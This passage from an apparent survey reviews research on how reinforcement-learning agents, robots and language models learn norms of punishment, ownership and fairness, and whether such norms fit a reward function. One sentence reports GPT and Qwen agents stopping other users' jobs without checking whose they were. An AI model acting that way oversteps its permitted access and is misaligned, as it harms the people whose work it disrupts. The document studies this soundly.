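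Sometimes the leading colour was blue, which nobody prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn that pattern and the moral reward reinforces it. Once the field had been replanted in red, half the group would earn double the reward, without reducing what the other half earns. But an agent that starts replanting in red gets punished.

In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with public records. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training in the same game, returns rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues are not sure why. One possibility they suggest is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifiers get no more examples of it and stop predicting the group's disapproval. In the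 main experiments they therefore froze the classifiers after 50 million steps. This keeps the norm from fading, but it also means that a group that has settled on blue can't update which behaviour it classifies as deserving punishment.

### A pointless taboo that helped for a while

In that study, the agents' own early behaviour determined what the group punished. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the rules to study how agents learn to enforce and obey them.

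Eight agents forage for berries worth 4 each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry yields only 1. The delay makes it hard for a learner to work out which berry lowered its reward. Berries are plentiful, so the agents have no reason to compete for them and the game is not a social dilemma.

In some populations the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it cannot. Punishing another agent reduces the punisher's reward by 20 and the target's by 35. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives 35, for a net gain of 15.

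The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo. They first became good at punishing marked agents, and then learned to leave the berry alone because by then eating it reliably led to a quick punishment.

Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, which they call a *silly rule* because obeying it has no direct benefit. Agents with both taboos spent less time poisoned than agents with only the useful one. The extra rule led to more violations early in training, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Chasing a marked agent and aiming the beam take the same skill whichever berry the target has eaten, so the practice also improved enforcement of the useful rule.

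Each punishment of a marked agent lowers the group's total reward by 20, the value of five healthy berries. A poisoned agent loses 3 on every later berry, so a punishment produces a net gain only if it keeps an agent from being poisoned while it eats at least seven berries. The silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of training. When the researchers divided training into ten periods and corrected for multiple comparisons, the benefit was significant in the third and fourth.

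Differences between populations support the explanation, more strongly with one taboo than with two. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). Among the 15 with two taboos, the correlation was −0.50, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$).

The agents could not tell the useful rule from the silly one, because the environment marked violators of both and gave the same reward for punishing them. It would also have given that reward for enforcing a taboo on the most nourishing food on the map.

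### Who punishes, and who pays for it

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, compared punishment by the victim with punishment by outsiders. Five deep Q-learners played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 2000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (*direct punishment*), an agent from another pair (*third-party punishment*) or both, depending on the experiment. Each agent had a public reputation. Cooperating raised it by 1 and punishing a defector raised it by 2, while defecting lowered it by 1 and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In half the experiments, agents could use these reputations to choose partners.

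Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. In one version, an agent that punished a defector received 7 in return, for a net loss of 3, and no population learned to cooperate, even when a good reputation could attract better partners. In the other version, the agent received 12, for a net gain of 2, and every population learned to cooperate. Reputation and partner choice therefore did not solve the second-order free-rider problem, and the designers had to give agents a net reward for punishing defectors. MacGlashan and colleagues' agents had an equivalent incentive because they evolved a taste for punishing thieves.

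The table compares the populations in which punishing defectors was profitable.

| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Lowest of the three | Highest | Widespread at first, then very rare |
| An outsider | Higher | In between | Continued to the end |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Continued to the end |

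The populations that cooperated most had the lowest payoffs because agents sometimes punished cooperators by mistake. When an agent punishes a defector, the two lose a total of only 1, but when it punishes a cooperator, they lose 13. Where both partners and outsiders could punish, each game had twice as many chances for this mistake.

Direct punishers often punished cooperators for roughly the first 140 episodes, which discouraged cooperation. Meeting so many defectors then gave them plenty of chances to learn which targets were profitable to punish. They learned to avoid punishing cooperators, and cooperation rose steeply at about episode 350. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that third-party punishers learned less well because cooperation spread so quickly that they met too few defectors. The agents in the berry game also needed to encounter violations in order to learn.

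The simulation's designers also decided which punishments counted as just, and such a decision can have large effects. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) gave Q-learners different fixed rules for judging one another. An agent could give up 1 unit of reward to give another agent 10, and the agents were split into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. Under a rule called *stern judging*, agents earn a good reputation by helping those in good standing and refusing to help those in bad standing. Agents judged by this rule learned to cooperate, and the two groups did about equally well.

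Smit and Santos also tried stern judging within each group combined with a simpler rule between groups, under which helping is good and refusing is bad, whatever the other agent's standing. Some populations still became fair and cooperative, but often only the majority received the benefits of cooperation. No agent had a reward for discriminating, but the agents learned to treat the groups differently because their actions were judged differently under the norm depending on who was involved.

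### Inferring a rule from restraint

An agent that learns only from punishments cannot learn a rule that nobody breaks. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed agents that also learn from restraint. When others keep passing up something they would enjoy, these agents consider a rule against taking it as a possible explanation.

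They call their model a *norm-augmented Markov game*. Each agent starts with a list of possible norms and a prior probability for each. A norm $\nu$ is a function that returns 1 if an agent's history breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The agent assumes that everybody shares the same norms and usually follows them while pursuing their own rewards. It also dislikes breaking norms itself, so it subtracts an expected cost from its task reward:

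$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

Here $P_i(\nu)$ is the agent's current belief that the norm is in force, $C_i(\nu)$ is the penalty it assigns itself for breaking the norm, and $h$ is the agent's history. The designer supplies the candidate norms and the motive to comply, and the agent has to work out which of them the group follows.

Suppose a learner watches other agents come across an unguarded apple on somebody else's land. For simplicity, assume that they can only take it or pass by, and that nothing later depends on the choice. The numbers come from Oldenburg and Tan's experiments. An apple is worth 1, breaking the norm lowers an action's value by 1, the prior probability of the norm is 0.05, and the learner starts to comply once its belief in the norm reaches 0.95. It expects others to choose an action worth $Q$ with probability proportional to $e^Q$.

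1. Without a norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and passing by is worth 0. The probability that an agent passes by is $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$.
2. With the norm, taking the apple is worth $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as passing by, so the probability of passing by is 0.5.
3. Each time somebody passes by, the learner multiplies the odds that the norm exists by $0.5/0.27 \approx 1.86$.
4. The odds start at $0.05/0.95$, or 1 to 19, and have to reach 19 to 1. They must therefore grow by a factor of $19 \times 19 = 361$. Nine passes multiply them by about 265 and ten by about 493.

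The learner therefore needs to see others pass by the apple ten times before it complies. Its belief in the norm is 0.09 after one pass, 0.54 after five and 0.96 after ten. If somebody then takes the apple, the odds are multiplied by $0.5/0.73 \approx 0.68$ and the belief drops to 0.947, just below the level at which the learner complies.

The number of passes needed, ten in this case, depends on what the learner assumes about the others. If the apple were worth 3, resisting it would be stronger evidence of a rule, and seven passes would be enough. If the learner thought that the others lost 5 instead of 1 by breaking the rule, it would need only five passes. But a single theft would then cut its belief in the norm from 0.97 to 0.46, because it would expect hardly anyone to steal if the norm existed.

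Oldenburg and Tan tested the full method in a world with an orchard, a river that needed cleaning and plots of land marked as belonging to particular agents. The marks had no physical effect. One learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, including a ban on entering another agent's land to take apples. The learner had to pick these norms out from 68 candidates, and it learned most of them within 300 steps. Earlier methods that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error need millions of steps.

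The learner inferred too many norms, however. By the end of an episode it had identified 83% of the real ones, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. For example, it came to believe that agents must not move while the river was more than 55% polluted, because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty and so the learner never saw anyone move in those conditions. The learner also failed to recognise some real norms. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaners in apples, but they had to chase a cleaner to do so and often failed. The learner couldn't distinguish a rule that was hard to follow from one that didn't exist, so its average belief in this duty reached only 0.4.

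### How a norm passes on and how it disappears

A group that learns by observation can maintain a norm after its original members have died. Oldenburg and Tan simulated six agents with limited lifespans, three of which knew the norms at the start. Whenever an agent died, a newcomer took its place, initially giving each norm a probability of only 0.05. A ban on overharvesting survived this turnover even when agents lived for only 50 steps.

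The group forgot the obligations, such as the cleaners' duty to clean the river, even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to one role, and only two agents filled each role, so a newcomer had a single example to learn from. The agents also chose which norms to follow by sampling from their beliefs every ten steps. An agent halfway to the river might draw a set of norms without the duty to clean and go back to picking apples, which left its successor with even less cleaning to observe.

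The apple example shows how such a decline can feed on itself. Each time an agent passes by, the learner's log-odds rise by 0.62, and each theft lowers them by 0.38, so on average belief falls when agents pass by less than 38% of the time. If agents behave as the learner expects, those who follow the norm pass by half of the time and those who do not pass by 27% of the time. Belief then grows if more than about 48% of agents follow the norm and shrinks if fewer do. Below that point, each agent that stops believing gives the others more reason to stop. The rule disappears because the agents no longer expect one another to follow it, even if none of them has decided that it is a bad rule. This fits the view that a norm must be shared to be a norm.

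Norms can also emerge in this model without experienced agents to learn from. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together, the learners tried out possible norms, took one another's experiments as evidence and eventually agreed on a set. Many of these norms were useless. A rule against moving when facing east emerged in about six of the 13 runs, while a rule against taking apples from other agents' land emerged in about four.

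No agent in these experiments punished another. The designers had made the agents want to follow any norm they believed in, but Oldenburg and Tan point out that this will not always be possible when other people build the agents. Sanctions could then show newcomers that a norm exists and give agents that lack this motive a reason to comply. But an intrinsic motive to comply also lets a group keep a pointless rule without enforcement, because its members follow the rule whether or not it has a purpose.

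### Teaching a robot who owns what

The plots of land in those experiments were visibly marked as owned, but a robot in a kitchen or an office has to find out who owns things as well as what ownership implies. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, point out that a person who stops a robot from picking up a mug by saying it is Casey's communicates three facts: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot must not pick it up, and Casey's ownership is the reason.

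The robot stores three things separately: the probability that each person owns each object, a list of what it may and may not do with particular objects, and a set of general rules such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns". If it assigns a 75% probability to Alexis owning a wallet, and Alexis is the only person in its records, it assigns the same probability to the rule forbidding it to throw the wallet away. It does not throw the wallet away if that probability is above a threshold that the user sets.

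The robot learns general rules from specific corrections. When somebody forbids an action on an object, the robot searches for a rule that covers that object but not the objects people have let it handle. When somebody permits an action that a rule forbids, the robot narrows the rule. People can also state rules directly. If a stated rule conflicts with what the robot has already learned, it adds conditions to the rule.

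The agent can also infer owners from rules. Suppose it knows the rule against throwing away things that people own, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a cup belongs to Alexis and an independent 20% chance that it belongs to Blake. The probability that at least one of them owns the cup is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. If someone then tells the agent not to throw the cup away, Bayes' rule raises the probability for Alexis to $0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$ and for Blake to $0.2/0.6 \approx 0.33$. The two can add up to more than 1 because people can own things jointly.

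An unexpected correction might mean that the robot is wrong about the owner or the rule. Tan and colleagues use a heuristic to decide which. If more than 10% of the instructions so far contradict the robot's rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps them and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

In simulations with 20 blocks, three people owned five each and nobody owned the other five. A robot had to learn that it must not throw away owned blocks, pick up one particular person's blocks or collect red ones. When it knew all the owners and received the correct permission for every block, its rules were right 99.5% of the time. When ownership was uncertain and it received permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, they were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumed it could do anything.

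In a more realistic test, the robot tried to clear all the blocks and people corrected it when it went wrong. It made 6.32 mistakes on average when throwing blocks away, while a robot that learned nothing would have made 15. When collecting blocks, it made 6.30 mistakes, compared with 8.75 for a robot that learned nothing. It learned about ownership only where ownership mattered to the task. Its beliefs about owners were 82% accurate after throwing blocks away but 34% accurate after collecting them, because the collecting task involved one person's property.

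Tan and colleagues also put the system on a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. One user, Xuan, stopped it from throwing away a red object by saying that the object was hers. The robot correctly inferred that the other red objects were hers too, and finished clearing the table without touching them. It then refused when a second user, Jake, asked it to throw one of them away, but complied when he claimed to be the sole owner. The robot treats what people tell it about ownership as true, so someone could get it to throw away another person's belongings by claiming to own them.

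The system has no concept of borrowing, and its rules apply only to its own actions. It wouldn't protest if Jake threw the object away himself. Fonn and colleagues' review suggests that, in children, protest on behalf of others is the better evidence of a norm. By that standard, the system has learned only restrictions on its own conduct.

### Language models' judgements about ownership

Large language models have absorbed much human writing about property, so they don't need to be taught what "mine" means. Cases in which two people both have a reasonable claim are harder. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents 42 such scenarios. In one, a person digs up a piece of amber on a beach, a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and somebody else finds it. Others involve a lost dog that a stranger has looked after for years, a music box that a borrower sells to an innocent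 buyer, and a company's social media account that an employee opened in their own name.

Xiao and colleagues compared 108 people in China with 24 model configurations, ranging from GPT-4o mini to much newer systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In each scenario, respondents divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly they felt the thing belonged to each. Each configuration answered every scenario five times.

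The researchers measured the similarity of two answers as the share of points that would not have to move to make them identical. By this measure, a model's answers were about as similar to a person's (0.698) as two people's answers were to each other (0.700). The models' answers were much more similar to one another (0.829). The models also divided the points more evenly than people did. On a scale from 0 (one claimant gets everything) to 1 (equal shares), the models averaged 0.788 and people 0.506.

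The averages are similar, but the patterns of agreement differ. People reached a consensus in 18 scenarios, formed distinct camps in 14 and gave more scattered answers in the remaining 10. The models reached a consensus in 28, formed camps in 5 and gave scattered answers in 9. The table shows the typical answer of each camp in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
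| One person forges a sword from another's iron | The maker | Two camps, at 14 and 70 | Consensus at 70 |
| A couple have shared a tent that one of them bought | The buyer | Two camps, at 51 and 100 | Consensus at 70 |
| A wave carries off amber before its discoverer can pick it up | The later finder | Consensus at 100 | Two camps, at 40 and 70 |

Some people thought the couple owned the tent about equally, and others thought it belonged entirely to the buyer. The models gave a compromise that neither group favoured. An average is less useful to an agent that has to decide whose permission it needs before giving the tent away, though it may seem a fair summary of the two views. For the amber, people applied a strict version of finders keepers, in which seeing or uncovering a thing counts for nothing until somebody picks it up, but the models gave the first discoverer at least 30 points.

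The models also responded differently from people to context. When one person makes something from another's materials, both people and models give the maker less if the materials are valuable. The maker's share was 43 points lower for a gold necklace than for a rabbit woven from grass among people, but only 21 points lower among the models. In another comparison, the models gave a long-term holder of an object 16 points more when others recognised that person as its owner, whereas people gave 4 points fewer. The scenarios differed in several respects, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of value or of recognition.

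Xiao and colleagues measured how far each model's answers were from the full distribution of human answers, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Qwen 3.8 Max came closest, at 0.187, and Gemma 3 12B was furthest, at 0.522. As a group, the models differed most from people on transfers, such as unauthorised sales and gifts whose purpose had fallen through.

All the participants lived in one country, and Xiao and colleagues gave the models their instructions in Chinese, so the gaps might differ in other countries or languages. The study also tested only how models answer questions about ownership, whereas an agent at work may have to notice for itself that something belongs to someone else. For example, Paliskara and colleagues observed GPT and Qwen agents stopping other users' jobs when no one had asked the agents whose jobs they were.

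## Whether every norm can be written as a reward function

Most of the designs so far turn a norm into a number. Even Oldenburg and Tan's agents, which worked out which norms were in force, acted on them by subtracting a penalty from the task reward. This assumes that a suitable number always exists. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the assumption explicit in his *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If he is right, a designer who fails to express a norm of ownership or fairness has not yet found the right reward function.

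### When a suitable reward exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is everything an agent has observed and done so far. The ranking also covers gambles between histories. They prove that some reward function and discount reproduce the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

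1. *Completeness*: the ranking compares any two gambles, even if only to count them as equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, then at some odds a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
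5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on the event.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that each whole history has a value. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the change in that value, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it may require a record of the full history. The fifth axiom guarantees a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Q-learning normally uses rewards of this kind.

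Norms that limit the pursuit of reward can break the third and fourth axioms. Suppose an agent must gather as many apples as it can while committing at most half a theft per day on average. An honest day brings 4 apples, and a day with one theft brings 10. The honest day ranks higher because the day with a theft exceeds the limit. But tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average of 7 apples and half a theft, which is within the limit and brings more apples than a guaranteed honest day. The independence axiom rules out this preference, because it implies that replacing part of an option with something worse never improves the option. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

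A complete ban on theft satisfies independence but violates continuity. Compare an honest day with 5 apples, an honest day with 4, and a day with one theft and 100 apples. Under the ban, any gamble between the first and third days is worse than the 4 honest apples if it carries any chance of theft, so no such chance makes the gamble exactly as good as the 4 apples. A finite penalty always allows some risk. With a penalty of 1000, the agent would prefer a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of theft to the 4 honest apples, because the gamble is worth $0.999 \times 5 + 0.001 \times (100 - 1000) \approx 4.1$.

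Makarova and Abbas give the limits of a single reward as one reason for searching only among permitted policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic among the ways of stating goals that can express more than a Markov reward. A Markov reward has the practical advantage, though, of suiting dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Many planning and learning algorithms rely on this.

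### Treating two claimants alike

Some norms have no matching Markov reward, even when they involve no gambles. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who specifies a task for a learner as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths the learner could take. They prove that each kind of specification includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

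A simple norm of fairness has the same problem. Suppose an agent decides whether to give one claimant a share, and then whether to give one to a second. The norm is to treat them alike, so the agent may give to both or to neither. When the agent reaches the second claimant, the state doesn't show whether the first got a share.

Let $g_1$ and $n_1$ be the rewards for giving the first claimant a share and for giving nothing, and let $g_2$ and $n_2$ be the discounted rewards for the second. The four policies are then worth:

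$$V(\text{both}) = g_1 + g_2 \qquad V(\text{neither}) = n_1 + n_2$$
$$V(\text{first only}) = g_1 + n_2 \qquad V(\text{second only}) = n_1 + g_2$$

Each line contains the same four rewards, so

$$V(\text{both}) + V(\text{neither}) = V(\text{first only}) + V(\text{second only})$$

If each consistent policy were worth more than each inconsistent one, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. For example, if giving to both and giving to neither were each worth 6, the other two policies would also add up to 12, so at least one of them would be worth 6 or more. This holds for any rewards and any discount factor. The proof adapts an example from Abel and colleagues in which an agent must choose a different action in each of two states.

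Despite this result, a designer can make the agent obey the norm by rewarding every act of giving, since the agent will then give to both claimants. But no Markov reward can rule out unequal treatment here while leaving the agent free to choose between giving to both and giving to neither. That freedom matters when the better choice depends on the task. Suppose the agent gains 3 by giving to the first claimant and loses either 2 or 4, depending on the task, by giving to the second. Giving to both is then better than giving to neither if the loss is 2, but worse if it is 4.

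| Policy | Task return if the second share costs 2 | Task return if the second share costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 3 | 3 |
| Second only | −2 | −4 |

The best fair policy is to give to both claimants in the first case and to neither in the second. No fixed bonus or penalty for giving can produce both results, because the rewards for the first decision are the same in the two cases and the agent has no reason to treat the first claimant differently. Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

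They also checked how common such tasks are. In small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and tested whether a reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had none. Rewards were harder to find when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Norms of consistency are therefore likely to be harder to express as rewards, since giving to both and giving to neither differ in every decision. An efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward if there is one and otherwise reports that none exists.

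### What memory can repair

The obstacle disappears if the agent remembers what the first claimant got. The reward for the second decision can then be 1 if the agent treats the second claimant like the first, and 0 otherwise. Both fair policies are worth $\gamma$ and both unfair ones 0. Memory also solves the problem of varying costs. With a penalty of 5 for unequal treatment and no discounting, the value of "first only" falls from 3 to −2 in both columns of the table. The agent therefore gives to both claimants when the second share costs 2 and to neither when it costs 4.

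Another solution is to use several rewards at once. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of Markov rewards can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. For the two claimants, one reward could be +1 for giving to the first and −1 for giving to the second, and the other reward could be the reverse. If the designer requires both totals to be at least 0, with no discounting, only the two fair policies qualify. But the result covers only policies that don't choose at random. An agent that tossed a coin to decide which claimant got a share would average 0 on both rewards and so qualify, although it would never treat the two alike.

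Judging fairness can require a lot of memory when it depends on a long history. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 80,000 vaccine doses split equally between two countries. One plan supplies country A for two months before country B gets anything, while another supplies both every month. A reward based only on the final totals cannot favour the second plan. The paper proves that finite memory is enough only if the measure of how everyone is doing has finitely many possible values and a machine with finitely many internal states can work out the current value as events unfold. The measure therefore cannot be a count that can grow forever.

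The number of possible memory states can be very large even if it eventually stops growing. In one simulation, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps and can give each to any of five customers. The numbers of doughnuts the customers have received can take about 97 million combinations. To learn faster, the agent uses each real step to calculate what would have happened if these counts had been different, which it can do because it knows how its memory changes. This method produced fairer allocations than the other learners with memory did, both in the doughnut shop and in a simulation of bank lending.

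*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving past events less weight over time, which keeps the memory bounded however long the process runs. If each doughnut counts for 10% less with every step, no customer's count can exceed 10. Hughes and colleagues discount their running totals in the same way. Discounting seems reasonable for sharing doughnuts, since a lucky week long ago should perhaps matter less than one last month. It would be a strange rule for theft, because a stolen apple would gradually stop counting as stolen.

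### Who owns the apple

An apple that fell from a wild tree and one that another agent picked and put down can look identical in the state. If they do, a reward function that depends only on the state gives the same reward for taking either.

The fifth axiom shows why this is more than a badly chosen number. Let A be the future in which the agent takes the apple, B the future in which it leaves it, and $t$ the event that put the apple on the ground. If $u$ is the value of a history, the axiom implies

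$$u(t \text{ then } A) - u(t \text{ then } B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Since $\gamma(t)$ cannot be negative, the earlier event can shrink the difference between taking and leaving but cannot reverse it. An ownership norm requires a reversal, because taking the apple is better than leaving it if it fell from a wild tree and worse if somebody else picked it.

The remedy is to include in the state a register of each apple's owner, if it has one. With three agents and five apples, the register has $4^5 = 1024$ possible settings, which is manageable. The reward can then be simple, such as −10 when an agent takes an apple registered to another agent without the owner's consent.

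The hard part is deciding how the register should change, including whether an agent comes to own an apple by seeing it, shaking it from the tree or picking it up, and whether it stops owning the apple when it puts it down. Garbus and Pollack's agents traded by dropping food and then picking up what the other had left, so the register would need a rule for exchange. If dropping food meant giving up ownership, an outsider could take the food in the middle of a trade without breaking the rule. If the agent that dropped the food remained its owner until it said otherwise, an honest trade would count as two thefts.

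Designers have already chosen different ownership rules. In the finder-keeper model, food belongs to the agent whose territory it appears in, while in Flentge and colleagues' simulation, an agent owns the cells it has marked until it dies. People have also disagreed about who owns a sword that one person forges from another's iron. A reward function can enforce any of these rules, but it doesn't help designers choose between them.

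### Turning duties into outcomes

Philosophers have debated a similar question about moral theories. *Consequentialism*, in its simplest form, holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To *consequentialise* another theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism counts the same acts as right. James Dreier described a method for this in 1993, which is to include whatever is relevant about an act under the theory among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids theft, the fact that a theft has occurred counts as a bad consequence. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the method works for any plausible theory.

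Duties that apply to one's own conduct take some care to write as a reward function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentializing* gives the case of Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so Abe should break his if outcomes are ranked impartially. Most people think he should keep it. Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each person a separate ranking, so that Abe's ranking gives more weight to his own broken promise than to other people's.

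Brown (2011) objects in *Consequentialize This* that such a theory no longer requires everyone to maximise the same good. He defines consequentialism as the view that one ranking of possible worlds determines what is right for every agent in every situation, and proves that this is equivalent to three conditions. Each condition excludes some familiar moral theories, but a reward function is more flexible than Brown's single ranking and can avoid two of the three conditions.

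Under the first condition, whether a choice is right must not depend on who makes it. This excludes what Robert Nozick called side constraints, which forbid an agent to violate a right even to prevent more violations by others. In a Markov game, however, each agent has its own reward function, so the designer can choose to penalise each agent only for its own thefts. An agent then has no reason to steal to prevent two thefts by others.

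The second condition is that every situation must include at least one right act, so consequentialism cannot represent a moral dilemma in which every act is wrong. A reward function has the same limitation. It can penalise every option, but if there are finitely many options, one will still have the highest value, and the agent will take it. Neufeld's filter similarly chose the least bad action for a trapped Pac-Man.

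The third condition is that if one outcome is right and a second is wrong when both are available, the second must be wrong whenever the first is available. Brown shows that a rule that requires only doing well enough breaks this condition. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the highest total well-being available. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. Replace 120 with 60, and the threshold drops to 80, which makes 80 right even though 100 is still available. A reward function can still represent this rule because it depends on the state as well as the action, and the state can include the list of options.

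Some philosophers also object that a consequentialised theory gives the wrong explanation. It implies that theft is wrong because outcomes containing one's own thefts rank lower, whereas the original theory might appeal to respect for the owner. This objection matters less to a designer who only wants the agent to behave correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers with a similarly practical aim, such as Seth Lazar, who consequentialises his theory of duties to apply decision theory to uncertain cases.

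### One theft now or two later

Giving each agent its own ranking does not fix the weakness of the duty reward, which would lead a learner to break a rule once now to avoid breaking it more often later. Suppose a harvesting robot has a faulty gripper that will grab someone else's apple in each of the next two rounds unless it is repaired. The robot can repair it now, but only by taking a neighbour's spanner without permission. If every theft carries a penalty of 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, taking the spanner incurs a penalty of 10, while leaving it incurs discounted penalties of 9 and 8.1, a total of 17.1. A reward-maximising robot would therefore take the spanner.

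The robot loses 10 units of reward if it takes the spanner and 17.1, after discounting, if it leaves it, so it takes the spanner. A moral constraint against stealing would forbid this.

A larger penalty doesn't change the robot's choice, since multiplying it by ten only changes the two losses to 100 and 171. Dreier handles absolute prohibitions by giving the avoidance of violations strict priority over everything else. That would stop the robot from stealing for the sake of a valuable apple, but it would still prefer 1 discounted theft to 1.71. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* mentions another version, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. If the robot treated its own thefts this way, both options would be infinitely bad and it would have no basis for choosing between them.

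Other changes do make the robot leave the spanner alone, but each has a cost.

| Repair | Why the robot leaves the spanner | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discount later thefts by a factor below one half | Even an endless series of later thefts, one per round, counts for less than one now | The robot has little reason to avoid thefts far in the future |
| Count only thefts in the present round | Taking the spanner is the only theft that counts now | The robot doesn't plan ahead to avoid stealing |
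| Remove deliberate theft from the robot's options | It cannot take the spanner | The robot cannot make an exception in an emergency |
| Penalise a theft only if the robot could have avoided it at that moment | Taking the spanner costs 10 and the gripper's thefts cost nothing | The robot has no reason to prevent thefts that will become unavoidable |

The last repair shows that a Markov reward can express the constraint in this example. The original reward failed because it penalised every theft, whereas the constraint concerns what the robot chooses to do. A designer could also combine two penalties, such as 100 for an avoidable theft and 10 for an unavoidable one. If an unavoidable theft happened every round from the next round on, the total discounted penalty would be $10 \times 0.9/(1-0.9) = 90$, which is less than the penalty for one avoidable theft. The robot would therefore still leave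 the spanner alone, but it would have a reason to get its gripper checked in some permitted way.

For this to work, someone must decide which thefts count as avoidable, and the state must contain the relevant facts. The penalty of 100 is also finite, so a large enough gain from stealing would outweigh it.

### Whether right and wrong come in degrees

A reward can produce the right behaviour without representing what makes it right. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue this in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, using metanormative theory, the study of what moral judgments have in common with other judgments about what one should do or think. Every act is either right or wrong, and neither comes in degrees, whereas things can be good or bad to different degrees, or neither good nor bad. Because rewards come in degrees, Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that a reward can represent how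 good an act is, or how strong a reason is, but not whether the act is right.

This conclusion applies only to the reward, not to the policy. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that a policy can be right or wrong, and that an action is right relative to a reward function if it belongs to an optimal policy. If the best policy has a return of 20, one with a return of 19.9 is not optimal, and no policy is partly optimal. A sum of graded rewards can therefore determine a yes-or-no verdict.

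However, the verdict is a moral one only if the reward contains only moral considerations. In the game with two food stores, the optimal policy was to raid a full store even with a penalty of 1.5 for raiding. Few people would call the raid morally right just because it maximised the sum of the food and the penalty. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore want a separate reward for morality. They criticise a design by Noothigattu and colleagues in which Pac-Man learns an "ethical" policy from a reward that mixes points with penalties for eating ghosts. Neufeld avoids this mixing by using two reward functions, one of them for violations.

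Their other objection is that one number merges different kinds of reason. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but come across a drowning child on the way. You should save the child, but the promise still matters, which is why you owe your friend an apology. Similarly, if a starving agent takes a baker's loaf, the designer might assign +50 for saving a life and −10 for the theft. The total of 40 is the same as for an innocent act worth 40, so it doesn't show that the agent owes the baker anything.

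A reward function can still guide the choice when it merges the reasons. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticises the reward hypothesis but accepts that having several drives is not enough to refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if their importance varies with the situation, the state can record the situation. The state can also record the debt to the baker, and the reward function can apply a further penalty until the agent pays, as in the restraining bolts for duties after a violation. The agent would then take the loaf and compensate the baker.

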